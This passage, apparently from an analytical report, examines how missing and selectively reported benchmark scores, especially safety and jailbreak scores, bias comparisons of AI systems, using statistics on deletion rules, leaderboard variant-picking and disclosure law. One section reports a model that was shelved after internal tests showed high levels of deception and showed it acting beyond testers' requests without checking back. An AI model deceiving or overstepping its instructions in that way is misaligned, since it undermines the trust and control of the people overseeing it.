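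Individual answers are also less predictable than whole benchmark scores. Fisch and colleagues needed up to 16 factors to explain half of the variance in their tables, while two factors explained over 90% in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's complete blocks.

The guarantee requires the evaluator to choose the answered prompts independently of the prompts themselves, which is easy to do with a random draw. An analyst could apply the same formula to whole benchmarks if someone had picked a system's benchmarks at random from a list. The formula would fail if a developer picked them, because the average error on the chosen benchmarks could differ from the average error on the rest.

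### Using the text of the answers

BenchPress uses only scores. Helm and colleagues also used the systems' answers, assuming that systems that answer similar questions similarly will get similar scores elsewhere. Their method converts questions and answers into lists of numbers that reflect meaning, and measures how similar two systems are even if they never answered the same question. It then predicts a system's missing score on a benchmark from the scores of the five most similar systems tested on it.

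They tested it on 93 systems and 18 tasks from HELM, a public evaluation project, and on 45 systems and 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever. They chose these parts because the true scores were known, then hid some of them at random. When predicting a system's score, they left out all the other systems from the same developer. The table gives the average error in points.

| Source | Systems | Share of tasks covered | Low-rank completion | Text of the answers | Both combined |
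|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 10 | 50% | 13.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| HELM | 93 | 50% | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| HELM | 10 | 20% | 20.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Every Eval Ever | 10 | 50% | 10.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Every Eval Ever | 45 | 50% | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Every Eval Ever | 10 | 20% | 14.4 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

Low-rank completion improved with more systems and with more tasks per system. The text of the answers was most useful when there were few systems or few tasks per system. With all 93 HELM systems, the known scores and the text of the answers were about equally useful.

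The errors are much larger than BenchPress's 4.6 points, partly because Helm and colleagues report averages, which a few large misses can dominate, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians. Leaving out the developer's other systems may also have made the task harder, although BenchPress lost little accuracy in a similar test. For a new developer's first system, the larger figures may be more realistic.

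### What random hiding can and cannot test

All these experiments on real tables test predictions on scores that somebody had already collected. The researcher picks which of these scores to hide at random, so the hidden scores are missing completely at random (MCAR) among the known ones. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but the error could be much larger on cells that were blank in the original table.

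Even without selective reporting, random hiding mostly tests well-covered benchmarks, although most of the blanks are in thinly covered ones. A benchmark with scores for 60 of 84 systems has 60 cells to test and 24 blanks, while a benchmark with scores for 8 has 8 cells to test and 76 blanks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions got worse when a system or a benchmark had fewer known scores, so the median error over hidden cells probably understates the typical error for a blank. An analyst can reduce this problem by giving more weight to hidden cells from sparse rows and columns, or by hiding scores in a pattern that resembles the real gaps, as the tests on newly released systems do for release date.

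Helm and colleagues acknowledge that which scores are missing in real tables also depends on the developer and on how well people expect the system to do. Hiding known scores can't reproduce the effect of those expectations if they rest on unpublished results. Suppose developers withhold bad jailbreak scores, and these average 15 points below the published scores of systems with similar results on other benchmarks. An experiment could still find a median error of 4.6 points, because it would fit and test its predictions only on published scores. Its predictions for the withheld scores would be about 15 points too high on average.

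Simulated tables let researchers test other kinds of gap, because they know every true value. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, used item response theory, which estimates each system's ability, each question's difficulty, and how well each question separates strong systems from weak ones. Their standard simulation had 1,000 systems answering 1,000 questions, repeated 50 times, and they varied the share of missing answers and the pattern of the gaps. Their method roughly matched or beat the accuracy of competing methods and was up to 200 times faster.

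That result compares methods that all face the same gaps, so it doesn't show that the gaps were harmless. Qu and colleagues fitted only the observed answers and did not model why the others were missing. They also generated the data from the formula they fitted, and gave each system far more questions than any safety table has benchmarks. In their simulations without gaps, more questions per system made the ability estimates more accurate, while more systems mainly improved the estimates for the questions.

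Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a neural network on artificial tables, including some where the chance of a gap depended on the missing value. On real benchmark scores, the network did better than a standard regression method on an earlier version of the BenchPress data, but worse on MMLU and on MTEB, a set of tests for text-comparison systems. The comparison used known scores, so it doesn't measure how far off predictions are for results that developers chose not to publish. To measure that, someone outside the company has to run those evaluations.

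## What developers report and what they leave out

Developers publish far fewer scores on safety benchmarks than on capability benchmarks. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading systems of 2025 had reported scores on nine common capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. The developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability scores but only 5 of the 63 safety scores.

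| System | Capability scores (out of 9) | Safety and responsible-AI scores (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported only five safety scores for the seven systems, which leaves almost nothing to compare. GPT-5.2's only score is on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test that no other developer in the group reported. Of the 21 possible pairs of systems, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large could have a safety benchmark in common. Pairwise deletion gives at most that one comparison, and listwise deletion across all seven systems gives none. Averaging each system's available scores would compare GPT-5.2's single jailbreak score with another system's average on three different tests. By contrast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude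 Opus 4.5 must share at least six capability benchmarks.

These counts show how often developers report common benchmarks, not how much testing they do. A developer that publishes results only from its own jailbreak test has a blank in every column. Stanford HAI found the same gap between capability and safety reporting in its 2024 and 2025 surveys. Outside evaluators do little to close it, because the best-known ones mostly test reasoning, coding, mathematics and image tasks. Some safety tests don't suit every system. Stanford HAI notes that tests of refusals and jailbreak resistance apply more uniformly, but developers still vary widely in whether and how they report them.

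### Why a developer might leave a cell blank

Many scores may be missing because the developer never ran the benchmark. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those in industry said their safety evaluations relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. A company that works this way can test a system heavily and still have no score on any common safety benchmark. Participants often didn't know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. Five people recruited through professional networks and social media can't represent the industry, but their accounts fit the counts above.

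When a company ignores all public safety benchmarks, readers can infer little about any particular result from the gaps. But if it skips only one jailbreak benchmark because its red team has just broken the system, that score is missing not at random (MNAR).

Other scores are missing because of the age of the system or the benchmark. An older system may have no score on a benchmark that came out after it did. Developers also have good reasons to stop running old benchmarks. Systems may all score near the maximum, the questions may have leaked into training data, or changes in language may have made a hate-speech test out of date. These gaps largely follow release dates, which an analyst can take into account. Available-case averages don't adjust for release dates, so they can make a new system look worse if its developer reports only the newer, harder tests.

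Cost also limits testing, probably most for small developers and for benchmarks that need human graders or long agentic tasks. Whether these scores are missing depends on the developer's budget, which may be related to how safe its systems are.

Security is another legitimate reason to withhold details, especially about tests related to chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that some details of these tests could help people misuse AI. They recommend that a developer leave such details out of its public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers would then have some assurance that the developer was not using security as an excuse to withhold information.

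### When the same benchmark is not the same test

Two scores in the same column may come from different versions of a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new system. All three cards included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with problems in laboratory work. A high score on this kind of test is a warning sign because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon.

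OpenAI used a version of the test in which the system picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. The test's creators later recommended a harder version, in which the system has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

| System | One correct answer | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59% | 44% |
| o1 | 59% | 35% |

If a table used o3's score from the first version and o1's from the second, it would show a gap of 24 points, although the gap is 0 or 9 when both scores come from the same version. The main advantage of comparing two systems on shared benchmarks is that it removes the effect of difficulty, but this works only if both were tested on the same version. An analyst who relies on column headings may not notice when they weren't.

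Reed and colleagues compared the three system cards with STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, a report should state, for example, how many questions a test has, how the evaluator prompted the system, and how well human experts did. For one benchmark, the o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, but for another it met 8 of 22. The best result for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 5 of 19.

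Gemini's card gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while the other two cards gave human scores but no intervals. None of the three included a sample question or full details of how the evaluators got the best performance from the system.

Some omissions made results look less worrying. The Gemini card compared the system only with earlier Gemini systems. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, the virologists had taken the harder version of their test. The comparison also doesn't show why Google left out the expert scores.

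These cards were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Reed and colleagues excluded companies that published no card for their flagship system or said too little about these tests, so typical reporting was probably worse.

Some benchmarks are private. Anthropic's card included results on 33 unpublished questions about biological weapons. Other developers can't run that test, so its column will have scores only for Anthropic's systems and can't be used to compare them with anyone else's under any deletion rule.

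McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that developers sometimes report dangerous-capability results only for versions with safeguards switched on. These results understate how dangerous the system would be if someone found a jailbreak. Scores from versions with and without safeguards should not go in the same column.

### Picking the best of several variants

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A user enters a prompt and votes for the better of two anonymous answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each system. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) studied 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 systems. They found that some developers tested several unreleased variants in private and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard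 in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March.

Choosing the highest score produces a bias even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the variant's true score plus random error, and the highest score usually has a positive error. If the errors are normal and independent with standard error σ, the highest score is on average 1.5σ too high with 10 variants and 2σ with 27.

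Singh and colleagues tried this on the live leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a system from Cohere, where several of them worked. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other systems ranked between them. The confidence intervals extended about 21 points either side, so the difference could easily be chance. If those are 95% intervals, σ is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

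They also submitted two different variants of a larger system, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other systems scored between them. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error and probably reflects some real difference.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of the analysis. It put the boost from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the boost shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also said that every developer could test private variants, subject to capacity, and that its policy on unreleased systems had been public since March 2024.

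The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with a spread of scores and reported gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the size of the gain depends on an arbitrary choice of spread. If the variants really differ, some of the gain is real, because the developer has released a better system. Only the part due to lucky errors is bias, and new votes on the released system remove it.

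A fixed benchmark has no new votes to correct the error. If a developer runs 27 variants on the same 500 questions and publishes the best result, rerunning the winner on those questions removes only the randomness in its answers. The winner keeps any advantage it got from questions that happened to suit it. An evaluator would need new questions to remove this bias.

More exposure to a test can also help a developer train for it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a system's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't establish a similar gain on the live leaderboard. Still, it shows that if developers keep the prompts, extra runs may change future scores as well as measure current ones.

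None of this proves that developers select safety scores in the same way. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, and McCaslin and colleagues say variant-picking has happened with general capability tests and might happen with safety tests in future. They also point to selective safety evidence in other industries. Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

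### Small leads and the winner's curse

Readers usually don't know how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore asked how many hidden attempts a published lead could survive. Suppose a single variant that is no better than its rival would show a lead this large with probability p. In the worst case, where k variants' leads vary independently, the chance that at least one of them shows such a lead is

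P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Their main example is the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked systems by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. The leading system was 2.61 standard errors ahead of the next (p = 0.0045), which is strong evidence if there was only one attempt. With 11 independent attempts, P is just under the usual 5% limit, and with 27 it is 11.5%. A lead of 3.01 standard errors on a later version of the leaderboard would still be under that limit with 27 attempts, with P at 3.5%.

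Variants of one system tend to get the same questions right, so picking the best one inflates the result less than it would if their scores varied independently. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants can have the same effect as anywhere from 5 to 19 independent ones. Whether the leading system is still ahead after accounting for this inflation depends on how closely the hidden variants' scores correlate, which only the developer can measure.

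The correlation is also easy to get wrong. In one family of related systems, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, but only 0.46 for the score used in the ranking. That score weighted the benchmarks equally, so the smaller one, with 1,319 questions against 14,042, contributed 91% of the score's random variation. In ordinary comparisons that use an equally weighted average, one small safety benchmark can likewise contribute most of the noise that comes from the choice of questions.

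Hidden variants made no difference to whether most leads on that leaderboard were statistically significant. Yang and Chen checked 394 leads of one system over the next one down, and 391 were too small to be significant even if the developer had made only one attempt.

The winner's curse can occur even when every developer publishes everything. The top system in a table usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the questions happened to suit it. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from a benchmark and ranking the systems on each set. They measured how far each winner's score on the set exceeded its score on the full benchmark, then averaged these gaps and adjusted for the difference in the number of tasks.

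On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of the 173 systems tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

They checked the method by ranking systems on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top system's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The bias falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. None of the 14 benchmarks is mainly a safety test, but the same bias will arise whenever someone picks the safest-looking system from a table of noisy scores.

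The choice of deletion rule also affects the winner's curse. If two systems are equally good and their scores have normal errors, the winner's average is too high by about 0.4 times the standard error of the gap. In the earlier example with 40 runs for A, 10 for B and a correlation of 0.9, this excess is 0.6 points on the shared benchmarks and 1.1 points with available-case averages. Using A's extra runs doubles the winner's curse in that case, even though the empty cells are random.

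### Missing rows

A poor result can keep a whole system out of the table. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI then confirmed the decision. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the system had shown high levels of deception, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). It had also gone beyond what testers asked it to do without checking back.

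A table of released systems doesn't include GPT-6.1 Astra, even as a blank row. If developers released ten systems and shelved five others after bad safety tests, a table of the ten could have a fill rate of 100%. Listwise and pairwise deletion would then give identical results, because there would be nothing to delete.

A missing row for an unreleased system doesn't affect a comparison of two released ones. It does matter when an analyst asks whether more capable systems are safer, or whether safety is improving over time, because the data cover only systems that were safe enough to release. Safety is the outcome in that regression, and it also partly determines which systems are in the sample.

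Safety tests are meant to identify systems that should be shelved, so shelving one after a bad test is not misconduct. OpenAI publicly confirmed that it shelved its system for this reason. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other systems they have shelved without announcing it.

Leaderboards also have missing rows. LMArena says its policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available systems, so private variants never appear under their own names. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing users 205 of 243 public systems without announcing it, while the official list of retired systems had 47 names. LMArena promised to mark retired systems explicitly. A retired system's old votes remain, but users never compare it directly with newer systems, so comparisons with them rely on longer chains of other contests.

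### Epoch AI's answer to cherry-picking

Using scores that developers don't control can limit selective reporting. Epoch AI accepts that developers might publish only flattering results and that relying on those results alone could bias its Epoch Capabilities Index. It therefore runs some benchmarks itself and takes scores from independent leaderboards, which it says report results regardless of outcome.

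Epoch AI's index now covers 264 systems and 59 benchmarks. According to its list of sources, Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reported scores for the other 14. Most of those 14 are older tests of language and general knowledge, where selective reporting would probably have little effect on how recent systems compare.

Independently run scores help less with safety benchmarks. Cybench, a hacking test that Stanford HAI counted among its nine safety and responsible-AI benchmarks, is one of the 14 that rely on developers' scores. Almost all the tests that Epoch AI runs itself measure mathematics, coding, knowledge or puzzle-solving. An analyst can't use independently run mathematics scores to correct a selectively reported jailbreak column, especially if safety and capability are only weakly related. Safety tests that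 an outside organisation runs on every system would help more.

Epoch AI also leaves out some scores. When a system has several scores on one benchmark from different settings, such as different limits on thinking time, the index uses only the highest. This makes sense for estimating the most a system can do, but it slightly favors systems tested in more settings, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The index also excludes systems with fewer than four scores, which removes whole rows from the table.

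Independent evaluators can usually test only the systems that developers make available. Their runs can fill blank cells for released systems, but they can't restore the row for a system like GPT-6.1 Astra unless its developer gives them access.

### What disclosure rules require

The main disclosure rules in Europe and California do not require developers to publish scores on a common set of benchmarks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced systems. McCaslin and colleagues list the code among the commitments under which companies test for dangerous capabilities. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report, including evaluation results, on each covered system.

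The public may see much less. The code asks companies to publish a summary of the report if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The summary need only describe the risk assessment's results at a high level, and companies may remove material to protect security or commercial secrets.

SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced systems to publish a transparency report when they release a new one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore comply without publishing a score for bias, truthfulness or ordinary harmful requests. Developers may also redact trade secrets and information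 whose release would threaten public safety or security.

Under both sets of rules, developers must publish results for a particular system only once they release it, so a company that shelves a system after a bad test doesn't have to publish a report on it. SB 53 does require large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI systems, but those summaries are confidential.

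## How selective reporting biases each method

Disclosure rules let developers choose which safety scores to publish, so an analyst can't assume that scores are missing at random. Regression with listwise deletion can still give the right coefficients if whether a score is missing depends only on the predictors. Pairwise deletion generally gives the right coefficients only if scores are missing completely at random (MCAR).

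The exact condition for unbiased listwise regression is that, among systems with the same predictor scores, having complete data is unrelated to the outcome. Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR*, write this as R ⊥ Y | X, where R records whether the case is complete. Dropping systems because of their predictor scores, as in the simulations that deleted high predictor values, leaves the average outcome at each predictor value unchanged. Pairwise deletion can be biased even when this condition holds.

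### Two publication rules and one true slope

Suppose an analyst regresses a jailbreak score, y, on a reasoning score, x. Both scores are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the true slope is 0.8, so the error variance is 0.36. Every system has a reasoning score, but only half have a published jailbreak score.

The biases follow from the variance of the upper half of a standard normal distribution. The average square is 1 in each half, because the halves mirror each other, and the mean of the upper half is √(2/π), or 0.798. The variance of the upper half is therefore

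v = 1 − 2/π = 0.363

If an evaluator runs the jailbreak benchmark only on systems with above-average reasoning, x has variance 0.363 among the tested systems, and its covariance with y is 0.8 × 0.363, or 0.291. Listwise deletion divides 0.291 by 0.363, which gives a slope of 0.80. Pairwise deletion divides it by the variance of x across all systems, which is 1, and gives a slope of 0.29.

Now suppose developers publish the jailbreak score only when it is above average. Among the published systems, y then has variance v. Since x equals 0.8y plus an unrelated error with variance 0.36, the covariance is again 0.291, and the variance of x is 0.64v + 0.36, or 0.593. Listwise deletion gives 0.291/0.593, or 0.49, and pairwise deletion still gives 0.29.

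Milder selection also does damage. The table gives the slope that each method approaches as the number of systems grows.

| Share of jailbreak scores missing | Listwise, lowest reasoning scores untested | Listwise, lowest jailbreak scores withheld | Pairwise, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

The version of pairwise deletion that starts from correlations does somewhat better but is still wrong. With half the scores missing, it gives 0.48 when the gaps depend on reasoning and 0.38 when they depend on the jailbreak score.

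Listwise deletion keeps only the regression coefficients unbiased. When the evaluator tests only the better reasoners, the slope stays correct, but the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.63 and R² from 0.64 to 0.39. *When not to use multiple imputation*, a section of van Buuren's textbook, states that estimating R² and the outcome mean still requires data to be missing completely at random (MCAR).

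A developer might instead publish a jailbreak-resistance score only if it is higher than the system's reasoning score predicts. Both deletion rules then give the correct slope of 0.80. But the errors among published results average 0.48 instead of zero, so the regression overstates every system's expected safety by about half a standard deviation.

Schauer, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the bias of complete‐ and shifting‐case meta‐regressions with missing covariates*, give a formula that helps explain why some selection bends the slope and some only lifts the line. At a given predictor value, the outcomes that remain are too high by roughly

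δ = Hσ²ψ

where H is the chance that a case is incomplete, σ² is the variance of outcomes around the regression line, and ψ is how much the log odds of being complete rise with each extra point of outcome. The slope is wrong if δ varies with the predictor. Suppose 80% of open-weight systems and 20% of closed ones lack a score, the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, and ψ is 0.1. The open-weight systems then look 2.0 points too safe and the closed ones 0.5, so the estimated gap is off by 1.5 points. The formula assumes fairly weak selection, but it makes clear that the labels MAR and MNAR don't settle whether listwise deletion is biased.

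### When the selectively reported score is a predictor

Suppose an outside evaluator has measured agent safety for every system, and an analyst wants to predict it from jailbreak scores, which developers publish only when the scores are above average. The gaps are MNAR, but listwise deletion is still correct because the agent-safety result did not affect whether developers published.

More sophisticated methods can do worse here. With the same variances and true slope as before, listwise deletion gives 0.80, while maximum likelihood under the MAR assumption gives 1.06. Maximum likelihood uses the published systems to estimate how jailbreak scores vary with agent safety, then wrongly applies that relationship to the others. White and Carlin (2010), in *Bias and efficiency of multiple imputation compared with complete-case analysis*, found a bias in the same direction for multiple imputation,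 which also usually assumes MAR. They warned against choosing between the methods by comparing standard errors.

The advantage reverses if developers wait for the agent-safety results and publish jailbreak scores only for systems that did well. Which jailbreak scores are missing then depends on the observed agent-safety results, so the scores are missing at random (MAR). Maximum likelihood recovers 0.80, while listwise deletion gives 0.49.

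We usually can't tell from the data which assumption holds, but Bartlett and colleagues argue that the one behind listwise deletion is sometimes more believable, such as when people's willingness to report their drinking depends on how much they drink but not on their blood pressure. This assumption may also be plausible when the predictor was measured long before the outcome. A developer that publishes a jailbreak score at launch can't have based that decision on an agent-safety test run six months later. But if the developer had already run a similar test in private, the outcome could still have influenced the decision.

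With one predictor, pairwise deletion gives the same slopes as listwise deletion in these examples, because the predictor's variance and its covariance with the outcome come from the same systems. The slopes differ once the regression also includes a fully reported predictor. In the earlier agent-safety regression, reasoning and jailbreak scores correlate at 0.5 and both coefficients are 0.5. If developers publish only above-average jailbreak scores, the listwise estimates still approach 0.50 for both coefficients, but the pairwise estimates approach 0.68 for reasoning and 0.41 for the jailbreak score.

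Little (1992), in *Regression with Missing X's*, tried listwise and pairwise deletion on a survey of 294 people in Los Angeles. The regression predicted depression from income, age, general health and days spent in bed. In the first test, Little deleted about half the income values at random. The second test made high incomes more likely to be missing, and the third made income more likely to be missing for people with high depression scores. The table gives the income coefficient, which was −0.74 before any deletion.

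| Which incomes were missing | Listwise deletion | Pairwise deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.95 | −1.08 |
| Mostly high incomes | −0.86 | −0.59 |
| Mostly people with high depression scores | −0.11 | −0.26 |

These are single datasets with large standard errors, so the first two rows don't show which rule is better. Even random deletion moved both estimates a long way. The last row is more informative, because selection on the outcome nearly erased the relationship under listwise deletion. The reported standard error was 0.28, close to the 0.25 from the full survey, so the analyst would have seen no sign of the problem in the output. For the three predictors with no gaps, pairwise deletion gave estimates closer to the full-data coefficients than listwise deletion did. Little attributed pairwise deletion's acceptable performance to the moderate correlations between predictors.

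Some analysts avoid the covariance matrix and fit a separate regression for each predictor, using every case where that predictor is observed. Schauer and colleagues call this shifting-case analysis. It adds a problem even under MCAR, because each regression leaves out the other predictors. In the agent-safety example, regressing on reasoning alone gives a coefficient of 0.75 instead of 0.50, because it includes part of the effect of jailbreak resistance.

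### Limits of the listwise guarantee

Listwise deletion can also bias the estimate when the regression has the wrong form. Allison warns that if the coefficients differ between subgroups, listwise deletion shifts the estimate towards whichever group has more complete cases. Suppose the slope on reasoning is 0.8 among systems with above-average reasoning scores and 0.2 among the rest. A straight line fitted to all the systems has a slope of 0.5, but an analyst with jailbreak scores only for the better reasoners would get 0.8.

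The regression also has to include anything that affects both publication and the outcome. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a study of teenage cannabis use and later depression. If the mother's substance use affects both the child's depression and whether the child reports using cannabis, the listwise estimate is biased unless the regression includes the mother's substance use. A developer's investment in safety could play the same role in a benchmark table, because well-resourced safety teams may produce safer systems and publish more scores. If so, the analyst needs to include a measure of that investment or an effect for each developer.

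Hughes and colleagues explain that the slope in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, is also unbiased when publication depends on the outcome alone. If developers publish 90% of passes and 30% of failures, the odds of passing look three times too high for every kind of system, but the estimated effect of reasoning on those odds is correct. This no longer holds if the analyst created the yes-or-no outcome by applying a threshold to a continuous score, as with many safety pass marks, and publication depended on that score.

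This doesn't make listwise deletion the best general choice. White and Carlin found that multiple imputation tended to be less biased under more general patterns of missing data. Hughes and colleagues preferred multiple imputation in their example, a study of adult body mass index where having complete data was associated with the outcome.

### Comparing two systems' averages

A comparison of averages has no predictors to account for selective reporting. Howell, in *The Treatment of Missing Data*, describes a trial of a blood-pressure treatment in which patients who don't benefit drop out. Average blood pressure falls among the patients who stay, even if the treatment did little for the original group.

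Suppose two systems in a benchmark table, A and B, are equally good, and each score splits into level, difficulty and residual as before. Difficulty has a standard deviation of 15 points and residuals have a standard deviation of 5, and all are normal and independent. A publishes every score and B publishes half.

If B publishes only its above-average raw scores, they exceed its overall average by an expected 0.798 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a raw score is √(15² + 5²), or 15.8 points, so available-case averages favour B by 12.6 points. Most of that excess comes from easy benchmarks, where A also scores well. Difficulty accounts for 90% of the variance, so A's average on the shared benchmarks is 11.4 points above its overall average, and the shared comparison favours B by only 1.3 points. More generally, under this rule the shared comparison keeps a fraction 1 − r of the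 available-case bias, where r is the correlation between the two systems' scores.

If B instead publishes a score wherever its residual is positive, the published benchmarks are no easier than the rest. B's residuals on them average 0.798 × 5, or 4.0 points, so both comparisons favour B by that amount. This rule is plausible for a developer that knows roughly what comparable systems score and withholds its own score when it is lower.

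Other rules give different orderings. In the table below, positive numbers are false leads for B and negative numbers are false leads for A. The regression adjustment uses a slope estimated from the shared benchmarks. The last column assumes the analyst knows each benchmark's exact difficulty and subtracts it before averaging.

| Half of the benchmarks that B publishes | Available-case averages | Shared benchmarks | Regression adjustment | Difficulty known |
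|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The easier half | 12.0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Those where A scored above its average | 11.4 | −1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Those where B scored above its average | 12.6 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Those where B's residual is positive | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Those where B beat A | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

The regression adjustment is also correct when B decides which scores to report based only on A's published scores, which is a missing-at-random (MAR) rule. When B decides based on its own raw scores, the adjustment has nearly four times the bias of the plain shared comparison, partly because this selection flattens the estimated slope.

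However, comparing models only on shared benchmarks can sometimes increase bias. If B's developer publishes only the scores that beat A's, B wins on every shared benchmark. Available-case averages reduce this bias by including A's results on the other benchmarks.

Agreement between the two methods is therefore only weak evidence that selective reporting hasn't biased them. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, averages whatever outputs are available for its 18 systems. Rescoring on only the scenarios that every system had completed changed the positions of seven systems in the middle of the ranking but left the top and bottom unchanged. This rescoring is a useful check for uneven difficulty, and only 1.15% of the outputs were missing. In a mostly empty safety table, the same result would not be evidence against selection on residuals, which can shift both averages equally.

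### More runs, same bias

The bias depends on the publication rule, not on the number of benchmarks. If B's developer runs four times as many tests but still hides the same half, the standard error halves but the false lead doesn't shrink. The table below shows how often a 95% confidence interval from the shared benchmarks would exclude zero, treating the standard error as known. Since A and B are equally good, this should happen 5% of the time.

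| Shared benchmarks | Standard error, B selects on residuals | Interval excludes zero | Standard error, B selects on raw scores | Interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.85 | 58% | 2.20 | 9% |
| 40 | 0.92 | 99% | 1.10 | 21% |
| 160 | 0.46 | Almost always | 0.55 | 63% |

When selection is on raw scores, noise obscures the bias with ten benchmarks, but with 160 the analyst would usually declare B safer. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in AI judges, which systematically favoured whichever answer came second. More comparisons under the same procedure would not remove that preference.

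Repeating the published runs removes only the part of the bias that came from run-to-run noise, as with picking the best of several variants. If that noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and is part of the 5-point residual, rerunning every benchmark that B published and reporting all the new results would cut the false lead from 4.0 points to 3.4.

Adding runs in the withheld cells reduces the bias. The bias in an average equals the share of scores missing multiplied by the difference between the published and missing averages. Under the residual rule, B's published scores average 4.0 points above expectation and its withheld scores 4.0 below. Half of its scores are missing, so the bias is half of the 8-point difference, or 4.0 points. The false lead would be 1.7 points if B withheld only its worst fifth of residuals, and zero if someone filled every gap.

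### When the biases cancel

If the developers of A and B both publish only scores with positive residuals, each system gains 4.0 points and the gap between them is correct. The gap is also correct on the benchmarks they share, because both systems' scores are inflated by the same amount there. Two equally good systems are also rated equal if both developers publish only above-average raw scores.

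Equally selective reporting preserves the ranking of two systems but makes each look safer than it is. Suppose a release policy requires an average of 70 and both systems truly average 68. If selection on residuals raises both averages to 72, both systems would wrongly pass.

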